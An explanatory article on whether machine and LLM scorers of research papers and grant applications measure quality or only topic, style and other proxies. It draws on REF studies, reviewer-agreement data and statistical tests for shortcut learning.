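# Machine scoring of research papers and grant applications: does it measure quality, or topic and style?

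## How expert review produces scores and how machines learn to predict them

In peer review, researchers judge one another's work before a journal publishes it, a funder pays for it or a government rewards the university behind it. When many documents compete, the review usually ends in a score. A learned scorer is a machine learning system that produces such a score for a research paper or grant application. Some learned scorers are trained models, which their developers fit to scores that experts gave in the past. Others are LLM scorers, which use a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Someone gives the model the assessment criteria and a document, and asks for a score. Both kinds agree with experts well above chance in at least some fields, but the reason is disputed. Their scores may reflect the merit of the research, or they may reflect the topic, the writing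 style, the journal and other things that tend to accompany high marks.

### What an expert score records

Reviewers help a journal editor or conference chair decide whether to accept a paper. They write comments, many of them about what the authors could still change, and often fill in a form. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes reviews built on the guidelines of a computational linguistics society, with scores from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, including originality, impact and an overall recommendation. The society's 2017 conference accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions, so a score there reflects whether a paper was good enough for that conference in that year, which is a narrower judgment than whether it was good in general.

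Grant panels judge research that has not been done yet. They consider whether the question deserves money, the method would answer it and the team could carry it out. Typically, outside reviewers score each application, the panel ranks the applications, and money goes to the highest-ranked ones until the budget runs out. A grant score is therefore partly a forecast, which can't be checked against results if the project is rejected and never carried out.

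National assessments judge research that has already been done. Most of the large studies of learned scorers depend on the UK's assessment, the Research Excellence Framework (REF). For REF 2021, expert sub-panels assessed work in 34 broad fields, the Units of Assessment (UoAs). Universities chose what to submit, so the panels mostly saw what each department thought was its best work. They judged it on rigour, originality and significance. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, describe rigour as how far the care taken in the research makes false conclusions unlikely, originality as novelty in the goal, methods or findings, and significance as the work's actual or likely value to scholarship or society.

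REF 2021 then defined five levels across the three criteria:

- 4\*: world-leading
- 3\*: internationally excellent, but short of the highest standards
- 2\*: recognised internationally
- 1\*: recognised nationally
- unclassified: below that, or not research by the REF's definition

The panels add detail to these thin definitions. *Main Panel B supplementary criteria*, guidance for assessors in the physical sciences, engineering and mathematics, lists signs of 4\* work such as setting the agenda of a field or having a major influence on it. An assessor cannot judge these from the paper alone without knowing what others in the field are doing and care about.

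The results of the next exercise, REF 2029, will inform the allocation of about £2 billion of public money a year, according to the team running it (REF 2029, 2026). Higher scores also bring disproportionately more money. *Can REF output quality scores be assigned by AI?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) uses a funding calculation in which a 4\* article counts in full, a 3\* article counts for a quarter of that, and anything lower counts for nothing.

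REF assessors follow public guidelines, but they do not explain individual scores to the universities. Thelwall and Yang note that the REF destroyed those scores as a matter of policy and published only the percentage of each submission at each level. Researchers who want to check a machine against REF experts therefore usually have to compare its scores with a department's average.

### Why institutions want a machine to do it

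Machines are being used in review mostly because there is too much for people to read. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people. Verma points out that nearly all reviewers work unpaid, and that much of the load falls on graduate students and junior staff. The conference added one machine-written review to each of the 22,977 papers that passed its initial checks, and its system produced all the reviews in under a day.

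The REF has a slower version of the same problem. Thelwall and colleagues' report for the UK's higher education funding bodies counts more than a thousand experts reviewing for about a year. Funders have also begun experimenting, and at least one has tried software that picks out proposals unlikely to win funding.

The final guidance for REF 2029 came out in November 2026. Despite this demand, it limits AI in the assessment process to internal administration and leaves quality to human judgement, according to *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives* (Roberts, 2026).

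### Trained models

Training a scoring model requires documents that experts have already scored. Thelwall and colleagues had provisional REF 2021 scores for 148,977 journal articles, and their system followed the usual steps.

1. Turn each document into a list of features. They used about 1,000 per article: citation counts adjusted for field and year, the journal's name and citation rate, the authors' track record, and words and short phrases from the title, abstract and keywords.
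2. Fit a function from features to scores. One of their better methods was the random forest, a large collection of decision trees that each sort articles by simple tests on the features and then vote.
3. Check the function on scored articles that played no part in the fitting.
4. Apply it to articles without scores. The system returns a predicted score and an estimate of how likely that prediction is to be correct.

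Fitting means searching for the function *f* that makes the average penalty

(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), sᵢ)

as small as possible. Here xᵢ is the feature list of article *i*, sᵢ is the score the experts gave it, and L is a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from that score. Quality does not appear anywhere in the expression. Nor does anything on the feature list require following the paper's argument.

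### LLM scorers

An LLM scorer is usually not fitted to expert scores. In *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026) had a model score 58 articles from one British information science department. Its standing instructions were the REF 2021 guidelines for assessors in the arts, humanities and some social sciences, lightly reworded. Each request was "Score this article", followed by the text. The model then wrote a report on the article's originality, significance and rigour, with a score.

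Extracting a score from a report can take a separate step, because some reports contain no clear score. The rule in *Designing large language model prompts to extract scores from messy text* (2026) is to use the overall score if there is one, otherwise to average the three criterion scores if all three are present, and otherwise to record the score as missing.

Langfeldt and colleagues repeated the request 30 times per article and averaged the scores. They vary because an LLM produces text by drawing each next token (a short string of characters) from a set of probabilities, so the same request can end in a 3\* one time and a 4\* the next. Thelwall and Yang explain that the average can show differences between articles that would usually get the same score. Thirty scores of 3\* suggest a clear 3\*, while twenty-five scores of 3\* and five of 4\* average about 3.17, which suggests the article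 is probably a bit better than the typical 3\*. They also tried calculating the score directly from the model's probabilities, so that 60% on 3\* and 40% on 4\* gives 3.4. This worked slightly better. For grant proposals, *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) describes also varying the wording, with two versions of the instructions and five of the request, for up to ten scores per proposal from each model.

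Averaging matters even more because the raw scores bunch together. When Langfeldt and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the articles as PDF files, it gave a score of 3 in 1,657 of 1,740 runs. A score of 3.05 is almost meaningless unless it is compared with the other articles' scores, so researchers generally use LLM scores to rank a set of articles rather than as star ratings.

Langfeldt and colleagues think this is a guess rather than an evaluation, mainly because scores from the title and abstract alone tracked the department's own ratings about as well as scores from the full text did. A defender of the method might reply that this finding shouldn't be given too much weight, since an abstract may sum up merits that peer reviewers have already checked, and a guess based on it can be well informed.

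The written reports weaken that defence. ChatGPT's report on one study, based on the abstract, criticised it for giving too little detail about its sample and data coding, although the full article described both. The human reviewers were more specific and drew on knowledge of their field. They judged that one article's results might be useful where the study took place but would hardly be noteworthy elsewhere, while Gemini's report credited the same article with "international excellence". The sample is small, and newer models may do better than those the team tested in March 2025. But researchers rarely write that their work is only of local interest, so a scorer that relies on how a paper describes its own importance will tend to miss this.

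### The target is what experts said

It helps to write an expert's score as a sum:

s = q + b + e

Here q is the merit of the work, b is any systematic leaning of the experts for or against work of its kind, and e is chance, such as which assessor happened to get the paper. Thelwall and Yang doubt that a "true score" exists on which almost all experts would agree, so q is a convenient assumption. If the penalty L is the squared difference, the best prediction for a document is the average expert score of all documents with the same features. Any feature that helps predict that average lowers the training error, whether it correlates with q, because a journal selects good work, or with b, because the journal's name impresses assessors.

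A proxy is a feature that tends to accompany high expert scores but is not itself research quality. Kousha and Thelwall (2024), in *Factors associating with or predicting more cited or higher quality journal articles*, reviewed a wide range of features associated with quality or citations in some fields, and found evidence of cause and effect for hardly any. One example is a colon in the title. If titles with colons attract more citations, the colon may make a title clearer, or it may just be customary in heavily cited specialities. The colon helps prediction in either case, but adding one would help an author only if it makes the title clearer.

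A proxy becomes a shortcut when a learned scorer uses it instead of the quality the scorer is meant to judge. The term comes from the wider study of machine learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. One of its examples is a system for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, which did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. The system had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, it could predict reasonably well with little information about the lungs. Ordinary test scans came from the same hospitals and carried the same tokens, so they could not expose the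 problem.

The same thing can happen with papers. Suppose two journals have 100 papers each, and the experts who score them make no mistakes. Journal A has 60 papers that deserve 4\* and 40 that deserve 3\*. Journal B has 20 and 80. A scorer that uses only the journal's name, giving 4\* to everything in A and 3\* to everything in B, gets 140 of the 200 right, compared with 120 for giving every paper 3\*. This gain in accuracy is real and would also appear on new papers from the same two journals. But all 20 of B's 4\* papers get 3\*, and the gap between the journals' average scores grows from 0.4 to 1.

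The target is harder to identify for an LLM scorer, because nobody fitted it to REF scores. Langfeldt and colleagues suggest that it draws on reviews and related text from its training, in some unknown combination, and reproduces common criticisms more easily than rare, specific ones. Developers also tune these models on which answers people prefer. Features that accompany praise in this material can also affect the score, and there is no feature list to inspect.

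### Inaccuracy, inherited bias and added bias

People often run together three different faults in a learned scorer.

A machine reviewer can be inaccurate without being biased. Verma and his co-workers had six OpenAI models review 137 papers from the 2017 linguistics conference, and four accepted nearly all of them. Those verdicts are useless for selecting papers, but they do not favour any particular group.

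A model trained on expert scores can inherit the experts' biases. If assessors mark down work from small universities for no good reason, the model will tend to do the same wherever its features let it distinguish that work. Closer agreement with the experts then doesn't show that the model's scores are fair, because matching the experts' scores includes reproducing their prejudice.

Machine scoring can also add a bias that the experts did not have, as the two-journal scorer does. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026), which covers 99,277 articles submitted to REF 2021, may show a real case. In many subjects, the length and linguistic complexity of abstracts correlated more strongly with ChatGPT's scores than with the submitting departments' REF scores. The study did not test cause and effect, so this is only a sign of possible bias.

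Comparing machine scores with expert scores reveals inaccuracy well enough, but it works poorly for the other two faults, inherited bias and bias introduced by the machine. An inherited bias affects both sets of scores, so the comparison doesn't reveal it. The comparison does reveal systematic differences between the two sets, but Thelwall and colleagues point out that even a large difference cannot establish whether the machine introduced a bias or corrected one. If a model scores women's papers higher than a panel did, the model may be favouring them or the panel may have been marking them down, and the panel left no reasons that anyone could check.

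## How closely machine scores match experts, and how closely experts match each other

Most tests of a learned scorer compare its scores with experts' scores. But experts disagree with each other, often by a lot, which limits how well any machine can do on such a test. This disagreement is also the best argument for machine scoring, because it means a machine only has to be about as good as another expert to be worth considering.

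### How far reviewers agree

Some of the best data come from grants, because many funders keep individual reviewers' scores, whereas the REF destroyed its own. For *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026), Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, whose reviewers scored applications from 1 (poor) to 7 (excellent). Their main analysis covers the 89,284 reviews that had complete data and at least one comparable review of the same application. On average, a reviewer's score was 0.57 points away from the mean for that application. The applications' scores didn't differ much from each other either, so this small gap doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers agreed closely.

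The intraclass correlation (ICC) takes this into account. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. If a score is the sum of merit (q), the experts' shared leanings (b) and chance (e), as before, then

ICC = Var(q + b) / (Var(q + b) + Var(e))

where Var means variance. An ICC of 1 would mean that reviewers of the same application always agree, and 0 would mean that they agree no more than reviewers of different applications. For a single review, it ranged from 0.18 at the Foundation Dam to 0.29 at the Norwegian Cancer Society. Note that shared leanings count towards the ICC. If all the reviewers overrate the same fashionable topic, the ICC goes up, so a high value means that reviewers are consistent and doesn't mean that they are right.

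Funders average several reviews, which cancels out some of the chance. If each review has an ICC of r, the average of k independent reviews has an ICC of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average of several reviews from the reliability of a single review. At the Cancer Society, averaging 4.68 reviews per application raises reliability from 0.29 to 0.65. At Dam, averaging 4.58 reviews raises it from 0.18 to 0.50. Even after averaging, 35% of the variation in scores at the Cancer Society and 50% at Dam came from something other than the application. Researchers commonly treat 0.75 as the threshold for good reliability, which would require 8 reviewers per application at the Cancer Society and 14 at Dam.

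The reliability of reviewers' scores also limits how closely a machine can match them. Even if a machine exactly predicted the average score each application would get from hundreds of reviewers, its correlation with a single reviewer's scores would be only between 0.42 and 0.54 for the two funders above (the square root of the single-review ICC). Its correlation with the funders' actual average scores would be between 0.71 and 0.81. Two individual reviewers' scores correlate at only about 0.18 to 0.29, so a machine that correlated with individual reviewers at only 0.4 would still match them better than they match each other.

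These numbers are for grants, and the ceiling for published papers will be different. The ceiling also depends on how varied the documents are. Dam's reviewers differed less in their scores than any other funder's, but Dam had the lowest ICC because its scores varied the least overall. The same effect probably lowers correlations for REF articles, since universities submit what they think is their best work.

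Differences in how harsh or lenient reviewers are explain very little of their disagreement. When Hesselberg and colleagues broke down the variation in how much reviewers disagreed, stable differences between reviewers accounted for 3.1% of it. Another 24.1% came from differences between applications, some of which divide reviewers more than others. A further 55.2% was unexplained, which includes individual reviewers' reactions to particular applications and chance. Most of the rest was a difference between funders that nearly disappears without the smallest one, which had only twelve reviewers. Correcting for every reviewer's harshness or leniency would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%.

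Reviewers whom the funders chose for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than the others, although Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that specialists may see more issues on which informed people can differ. If so, some of what the formula treats as chance is expert knowledge, and a machine that predicts the average reviewer would discard that knowledge.

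### LLM scores for published papers

A single LLM score is a poor guide to the score experts would give. In the study of 58 information science articles, Langfeldt and colleagues found no range of machine scores that corresponded to just one human score level. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (Thelwall and Mohammadi, 2026) cites an older test by Wu and colleagues on 15,000 biomedical articles, where agreement with a stand-in for expert ratings was barely better than chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.059, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

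Averaged scores are much better for ranking. Thelwall and Mohammadi took 500 articles from each of six REF fields in the health and life sciences, leaving 2,780 after removing duplicates. They gave the titles and abstracts to a range of models and averaged five scores per article. The rankings correlated moderately with expert scores, and medium-sized models that a university could run on its own computers did about as well as ChatGPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Only the smallest model, with one billion parameters, was clearly too small. Because many different models can do this, the ability probably doesn't depend on how one company built its system.

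A moderate correlation still leaves many mistakes. For example, if both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.4 means that the two sets agree about which of two articles is better roughly 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Agreement also varies by field. Langfeldt and colleagues report that earlier work found positive correlations in every field, but with large differences in strength. Thelwall and Mohammadi note that in most fields, ChatGPT-4o and its smaller version match REF scores better than citation-based indicators do, and these are the main numerical alternative. They add that their six fields may be fairly easy to score, because the importance of a medical study is often clear from its abstract, whereas much of mathematics, physics and the humanities depends on theory or technical argument that an abstract can't convey.

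Thelwall and Mohammadi didn't have REF scores for individual articles, so as a rough substitute they gave each article the average score of the department that submitted it. If 90% of a department's articles got 4\* and 10% got 3\*, all of them count as 3.9. This hides differences between articles from the same department, which will usually make a good scorer look worse than it is. But it can also make a bad scorer look better. If strong departments favour certain methods or a certain writing style, a scorer can do well by detecting those features without judging the quality of any article.

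As a check, Thelwall scored all 2,780 articles himself before the models did, and the main conclusions also held for his scores. This helps with the problem of departmental averages, but he is one person and not an expert in any of the six fields.

### Why averaging helps

In all 16 of their comparisons, Thelwall and Mohammadi found that the average of five scores matched the experts better than a single score did. Averaging can reveal differences already present in a model's scoring that a single run often misses. Suppose a model gives article A 3\* in 90% of runs and 4\* in 10%, and gives article B 3\* in 70% and 4\* in 30%. With one run each, the articles tie 66% of the time, B scores higher 27% of the time and A 7%. With the average of 30 runs each, B scores higher about 97% of the time.

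Whether B is actually better is another matter. Write the score from run *i* as

mᵢ = q + d + uᵢ

where d is the model's own consistent error for that article and uᵢ is the luck of the run. As the number of runs grows, the average of uᵢ shrinks towards zero and d stays exactly where it was. If the model overrates confident abstracts, thirty runs will overrate them more reliably than one.

Averaging over human reviewers helps more than averaging over repeated runs of one model, because each new reviewer brings different knowledge and tastes. Running one model 30 times is closer to asking the same person 30 times. Langfeldt and colleagues compared ChatGPT-4o's 30 reports on each article using numerical representations of their meaning. For full texts, the average similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97 for every article, where 1 would mean no measurable difference.

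Adding other models may help less than one would hope. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists examined reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. The issues raised by pairs of AI reviewers overlapped by 21.0%, compared with 3.1% for pairs of human reviewers. A panel of machines could therefore produce a very stable score that reflects a narrow range of views, and that score would appear highly reliable by the usual statistics.

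### Why don't full texts help?

Giving a model the full paper hardly improves its agreement with experts, even though an abstract contains very little of what an assessor needs to judge rigour. In some earlier studies, ChatGPT did better with just the title and abstract. Langfeldt and colleagues had only 58 articles, too few to show which input was best. But the PDF, the only format with the text, figures and references together, gave the third-lowest correlation of all their combinations of model and input.

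One interpretation is the defence mentioned earlier, that a published paper's abstract is a good summary of work that peer reviewers have already checked. If so, results for published papers may not apply to new submissions, which reviewers haven't checked yet.

The other reading is that the model responds to surface cues. Topic, confident wording and the names of respected methods all appear in the abstract, so a model that relies on them gains nothing from the rest of the paper. One of Thelwall and Mohammadi's results fits this quite well. Models trained to reason through a problem in steps had no clear advantage over ordinary ones, and when two of them displayed their reasoning, it mostly covered points that ordinary reports also include. Thelwall and Mohammadi suggest that pattern matching may work as well as reasoning here because an abstract offers so little to reason about. But even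 a perfectly fair summary would offer little to reason about, so the result doesn't rule out the first reading.

Technical faults are another possible explanation. Langfeldt and colleagues point out that LLMs can lose track of relevant information in long documents, and may mistake a criticism in the literature review for a weakness of the paper itself. Better models could fix these faults, and the models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025.

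The way experts score may also be part of the explanation. Full text can improve the match only if the experts' scores depend on something the abstract leaves out. REF assessors have hundreds of articles to get through. If they mostly separate 3\* from 4\* on originality and significance, and find few serious flaws in work that has already passed peer review, the abstract may contain most of what determined the score.

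Correlations with expert scores can't show whether a model measures quality, because a model that relies on good summaries and one that relies on surface cues could both rank published papers moderately well. Their scores would differ on an abstract that makes a weak study sound important.

### King and Worthington's comparison

The most impressive recent result for machines concerns written reviews. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI with human reviewers who had every reason to do well. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to review draft papers before journal submission. The data include 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review's quality as high or very high.

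Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice, once with the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools, and once with a purpose-written prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared the human and AI reviews in unlabeled pairs. It judged each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times.

The AI review written with web search won 132 of the 134 comparisons, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). In the other two, the preference changed with the order of the reviews. Three former journal editors also judged ten pairs each and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. In a separate check against the manuscripts, which used AI reviews written without web search, 57 of 1,039 assessments of claims in the AI reviews (5.5%) rated the claim incorrect, compared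 with 152 of 956 (15.9%) for the human reviews.

The AI reviews kept their advantage when King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether one AI favors another's writing (Turner, 2026, *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*). They also kept it when only reviews of similar length were compared. GPT-5.5 made its overall choice from the reviews alone, so it might have favored criticism that sounded good but was wrong. In a later check, it also had the full manuscript, and the AI review still won at least 132 of the 134 pairs (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*).

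The study has other problems that are harder to dismiss. The editors had not read the manuscripts, so they could judge how helpful a review looked but not whether it was correct. *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) reports other researchers' objections that almost all the papers were quantitative and that the editors may not have known the papers' fields. The study's authors also created and run rapidPeer, which they disclose. They didn't measure whether papers improved when their writers followed the AI's advice.

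The low error rate may not hold everywhere either. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* reports that AI reviewers made more incorrect points than the top-rated human reviewer of the same paper, although their correct points were more often significant and well supported. The top-rated reviewer is a higher standard of comparison than the average one, and the two studies used papers from different fields, so their results don't flatly contradict each other.

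Even with these reservations, I would not bet on the human reviewers in a repeat of this experiment.

### Useful reviews and valid scores

King and Worthington's result is of little relevance to scoring, because they did not ask anyone to score a paper. RapidPeer tells its reviewers to help the author revise and not to focus on whether the paper meets a particular standard. Turner also distinguishes helping authors improve a paper from deciding what to publish, and thinks an accountable person should still make the publication decision.

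A reviewer can be very good at giving authors useful feedback but bad at scoring papers. Feedback is useful if it identifies and explains real problems, because the author can ignore the trivial ones. To score a paper, the reviewer also has to decide how much each problem matters and weigh the problems against the paper's strengths. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that in the AAAI conference's trial, survey respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy, but the system had difficulty judging which issues were most significant.

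A model's recommendation to accept or reject a paper can be wrong even when its comments look reasonable. *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers* covers 300 manuscripts submitted to ophthalmology-related journals. Human reviewers initially recommended rejecting 73% of them, while ChatGPT and Gemini each recommended rejecting 2%. Models this lenient may still rank papers usefully, since they can rate some higher than others while recommending rejection for almost none.

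King and Worthington cite two other comparisons from 2026, with differing results. For 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, Rajakumar and colleagues found that human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. At a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews came from AI rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher than the human ones on five of seven criteria. The studies used different journals and measures of a good review, so it's hard to say which to rely on more.

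The cardiology study is more useful here because it tested verdicts as well as the quality of the reviews. *AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews of 20 manuscripts that the journal had accepted and 20 that it had rejected with those decisions. The editors thought the LLMs' reviews were better than the human reviewers', but the LLMs' verdicts were no closer to the journal's decisions. *At the heart of peer review* (Yu, 2026) gives the agreement as 67.5% for the LLMs and 71.9% for the human reviewers. Accepting every manuscript would have scored 50%.

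With only 40 manuscripts, the gap between 67.5% and 71.9% could easily be due to chance. The human reviewers also had an advantage, since the journal's editors had presumably read their reviews before deciding. Yu questions whether the editorial decision is the right standard. An editor's decision is also an expert judgement, subject to bias and luck, and a machine can match it for good or bad reasons.

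## How to test whether a scorer relies on proxies

Suppose experts rate 1,000 papers, half on topic A and half on topic B. They rate 70% of the papers on A as high, and 30% of the papers on B. A learned scorer uses only the topic, so it gives every paper on A a high score and every paper on B a low one.

| | Experts: high | Experts: low |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer: high (all of topic A) | 350 | 150 |
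| Scorer: low (all of topic B) | 150 | 350 |

This topic scorer agrees with the experts on 700 of the 1,000 papers. Its correlation with them is the phi coefficient, the usual correlation for a two-by-two table:

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Here a and b are the top row and c and d are the bottom row, so φ = (350 × 350 − 150 × 150) / (500 × 500) = 0.4. But the scorer cannot tell good papers from weak ones within either topic, because it gives every paper on a topic the same score. If a conference accepts the half with high scores, it accepts 150 weak papers on A and rejects all 150 good papers on B.

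A merit scorer that ignores topic and judges each paper, with some mistakes, can produce the same table. Suppose it correctly classifies 70% of the good papers and 70% of the weak ones on both topics. It then gives high scores to 245 good and 45 weak papers on A, and to 105 good and 105 weak papers on B. The totals match the topic scorer's, with 70% agreement and a correlation of 0.4. But the merit scorer gives high scores to 105 of the 150 good papers on B, and the topic scorer gives high scores to none of them. Agreement alone therefore can't show that a scorer measures quality, however many papers are compared.

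### Looking within a topic

The simplest way to tell these two scorers apart is to calculate the correlation separately for each topic. The merit scorer correlates with the experts at 0.37 on both A and B. The topic scorer has no correlation, since its scores don't vary within a topic.

A scorer that passes this test has some information beyond the topic, but that information may not be about quality. Topic A might contain a fashionable speciality and an unfashionable one, and the scorer might have learned to distinguish them. It might also be responding to writing style. Splitting the papers into narrower groups controls for speciality, until the groups are too small to give a reliable correlation. Correlations also tend to be lower in narrow groups, even for a scorer that doesn't rely on proxies, because the papers differ less in quality.

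### Searching for suspicious words

Checking within topics only works if someone already suspects the topic. Word-association tests can find proxies that nobody thought of. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, used them on 73,489 articles from 15 health and life sciences journals:

1. Score each article five times, take the average, and split the articles at the median score.
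2. For each word, count the articles in each half that have it in their title or abstract.
3. Use a chi-squared test to check whether the difference is larger than chance would usually produce.
4. Make the threshold stricter to allow for the number of words.

The last step matters a lot because testing many words will turn up some apparently significant differences by chance. Suppose a word appears in 12% of 5,000 high-scoring articles and 10% of 5,000 low-scoring ones. For a single word, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 14 times in 10,000. Anyone who tests 20,000 words should therefore expect about 28 such differences, even if the scorer ignores all of the words.

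The Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, so each word here would need a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large by chance) below 0.0000025. Thelwall used the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank k where the p-value is at most 0.05k/m, and keeps every word up to that rank. On average, no more than about 5% of the words it keeps should be false alarms. It would keep the example word only if it also kept at least 559 others.

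Neither correction helps if the articles aren't independent. A team that publishes ten similar papers can make its favourite terms look important, as Thelwall acknowledges. The tests can also miss combinations of words. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) points out that models able to exploit single words can exploit combinations too. A scorer might mark down papers that contain both "survey" and "students", but not papers that contain only one of them.

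Words on the final list are also hard to interpret. *Competency Problems* (2021), which analyses flaws in language datasets, assumes that no single word should predict the correct answer, so any word that does is suspect. That assumption doesn't hold for research quality. "Randomised", for example, may go with high scores because randomised studies are more rigorous.

Thelwall also ran the tests within each journal. If the journal *Viruses* is more selective than the others, the word "virus" will be associated with high scores across the whole collection because that journal's papers are better. Testing within one journal rules out that explanation if its articles are of similar quality whatever their topic. They may not be, because editors who find a topic exciting may accept average papers on it and hold other papers to a higher standard.

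### When one topic really is better

The experts in the opening example preferred topic A, and the table doesn't show why. Topic A may attract better-funded teams, and 70% of its papers may really be good. Or half the papers on each topic may be good, and the experts overrate A. The data would be the same either way, but a scorer that gives A higher marks on average is accurate in the first case and has inherited a bias in the second.

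This problem affects nearly every test that compares different papers. Thelwall had no expert scores for his articles, so he couldn't say whether the topics his models scored higher were also better. Even expert scores wouldn't fully settle this, because he notes that experts tend to score qualitative research lower, and that whether this is a bias is perhaps a philosophical question.

A difference in average scores between topics is only a reason to check whether the scorer would give two papers of equal merit different scores because of their topics.

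### Regression on suspected proxies

Regression tries to answer this by estimating the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. Thelwall and Kurt (2024), in *Research evaluation with ChatGPT*, took 117,650 articles from 26 fields and fitted, for each field,

score = β₀ + β₁ × year + β₂ × log(length) + country terms + error

where length is that of the title and abstract, and the country is the first author's. All the features have to go in together. Suppose abstracts get longer every year and a scorer rewards only length. Tested on its own, the year will seem to raise scores. With length also in the equation, its coefficient should fall to about zero.

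This works only if the features vary separately, which can be checked with the variance inflation factor. For each feature, the factor is 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of that feature's variation that the other features can predict. A factor of 20 means that they predict 95% of it, leaving only 5% to separate its effect from theirs. Thelwall and Kurt got factors typically above 20 when they included both length and its logarithm, so they kept only the logarithm, and none of the remaining factors was above 2.

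However, the equation has no term for quality. Articles with longer abstracts tended to score higher, but better articles may need longer abstracts, or better journals may allow them. Together, the features explained an average of 12% of the variation in scores within a field. The rest could reflect quality, unmeasured proxies, or both.

Adding expert scores to the regression can make a perfect scorer look biased. Suppose a scorer always gives a paper its true merit, and papers on topic A are one point better on average. The experts are unbiased, but half the variation in their scores within each topic is chance, which makes them roughly as noisy as the averaged reviews at the Foundation Dam. A regression of the machine's scores on the expert scores and the topic will then show a half-point bonus for topic A that doesn't exist. The expert scores are too noisy to capture all of the difference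 in merit, so the rest appears as an effect of topic.

### Comparing the machine's correlations with the experts'

Another test is to compare a feature's correlation with the machine's scores to its correlation with experts' scores for the same papers. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* does this for sentence length, word length and other measures of style. If sentence length correlated at 0.30 with the machine's scores and 0.10 with the experts', the machine might be giving sentence length too much weight.

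Noise in the expert scores can also produce a gap like this. Suppose sentence length correlates with merit at 0.30 and the machine measures merit perfectly. If half the variation in expert scores is chance, sentence length will correlate at 0.30 with the machine's scores but at only 0.30 × √0.5, or about 0.21, with the experts'. Random noise reduces every feature's correlation by the same proportion, so a feature with a much larger gap than the rest deserves more suspicion. So does a feature that correlates positively with one set of scores and negatively with the other, since random noise doesn't systematically reverse a correlation.

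LLM scores bunch together much more than expert scores do, so the two need to be put on a common scale before comparing groups of authors. In *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) converted both sets of scores to percentile ranks within each field and subtracted the expert rank from the ChatGPT rank. A paper at the 80th percentile for ChatGPT and the 60th for the experts therefore gained 20 points. They then tested whether papers with male or female first authors gained more. A difference between the two groups doesn't show whether ChatGPT or the experts are biased.

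### The problem with departmental averages

Most of these comparisons need expert scores for individual papers, and for the REF those no longer exist. The REF 2014 scores were destroyed on the ground that they were personal data. Research England, one of the REF's funding bodies, cited legal reasons for deleting the scores from the next exercise, REF 2021 (Research Professional News, *Research England cites legal reasons for deleting scores given to individual outputs*). Research Professional News also reported that Steven Hill, who chairs the REF steering group, has since outlined ways to let researchers use the 2029 data, such as keeping it in a secure environment.

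Until then, researchers mostly have to use the departmental averages described earlier. These can make a scorer that relies on style look more accurate than one that measures quality. For example, if department X submits 60 papers that deserve 4\* and 40 that deserve 3\*, all 100 count as 3.6. If department Y submits 20 and 80, all of its papers count as 3.2. A perfect scorer would have a correlation of only 0.41 with these averages, because it would give different scores to papers from the same department. A scorer that only detected X's house style would have a correlation of 1.

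Thelwall and Yaghi (2024), in *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?*, estimated this ceiling for each REF field. They drew random scores from each department's actual spread of scores, correlated them with the departmental averages, and repeated this 1,000 times. In many fields, ChatGPT's correlation was so close to the ceiling that they found it implausible, since it would mean that ChatGPT ranked articles almost exactly as the REF panels did, using only titles and abstracts. They suggest that stronger departments may write more ambitious abstracts. Differences in specialism could also explain the high correlations. In the field that combines psychology and neuroscience, the top department's articles were mostly neuroscience, while the lowest-scoring departments submitted social science.

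Dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling corrects for the averaging if the machine's errors are unrelated to departments. In the example above, an observed 0.2 would become 0.49. But the errors may well follow departmental style or specialism, which is what a test for proxies is meant to detect.

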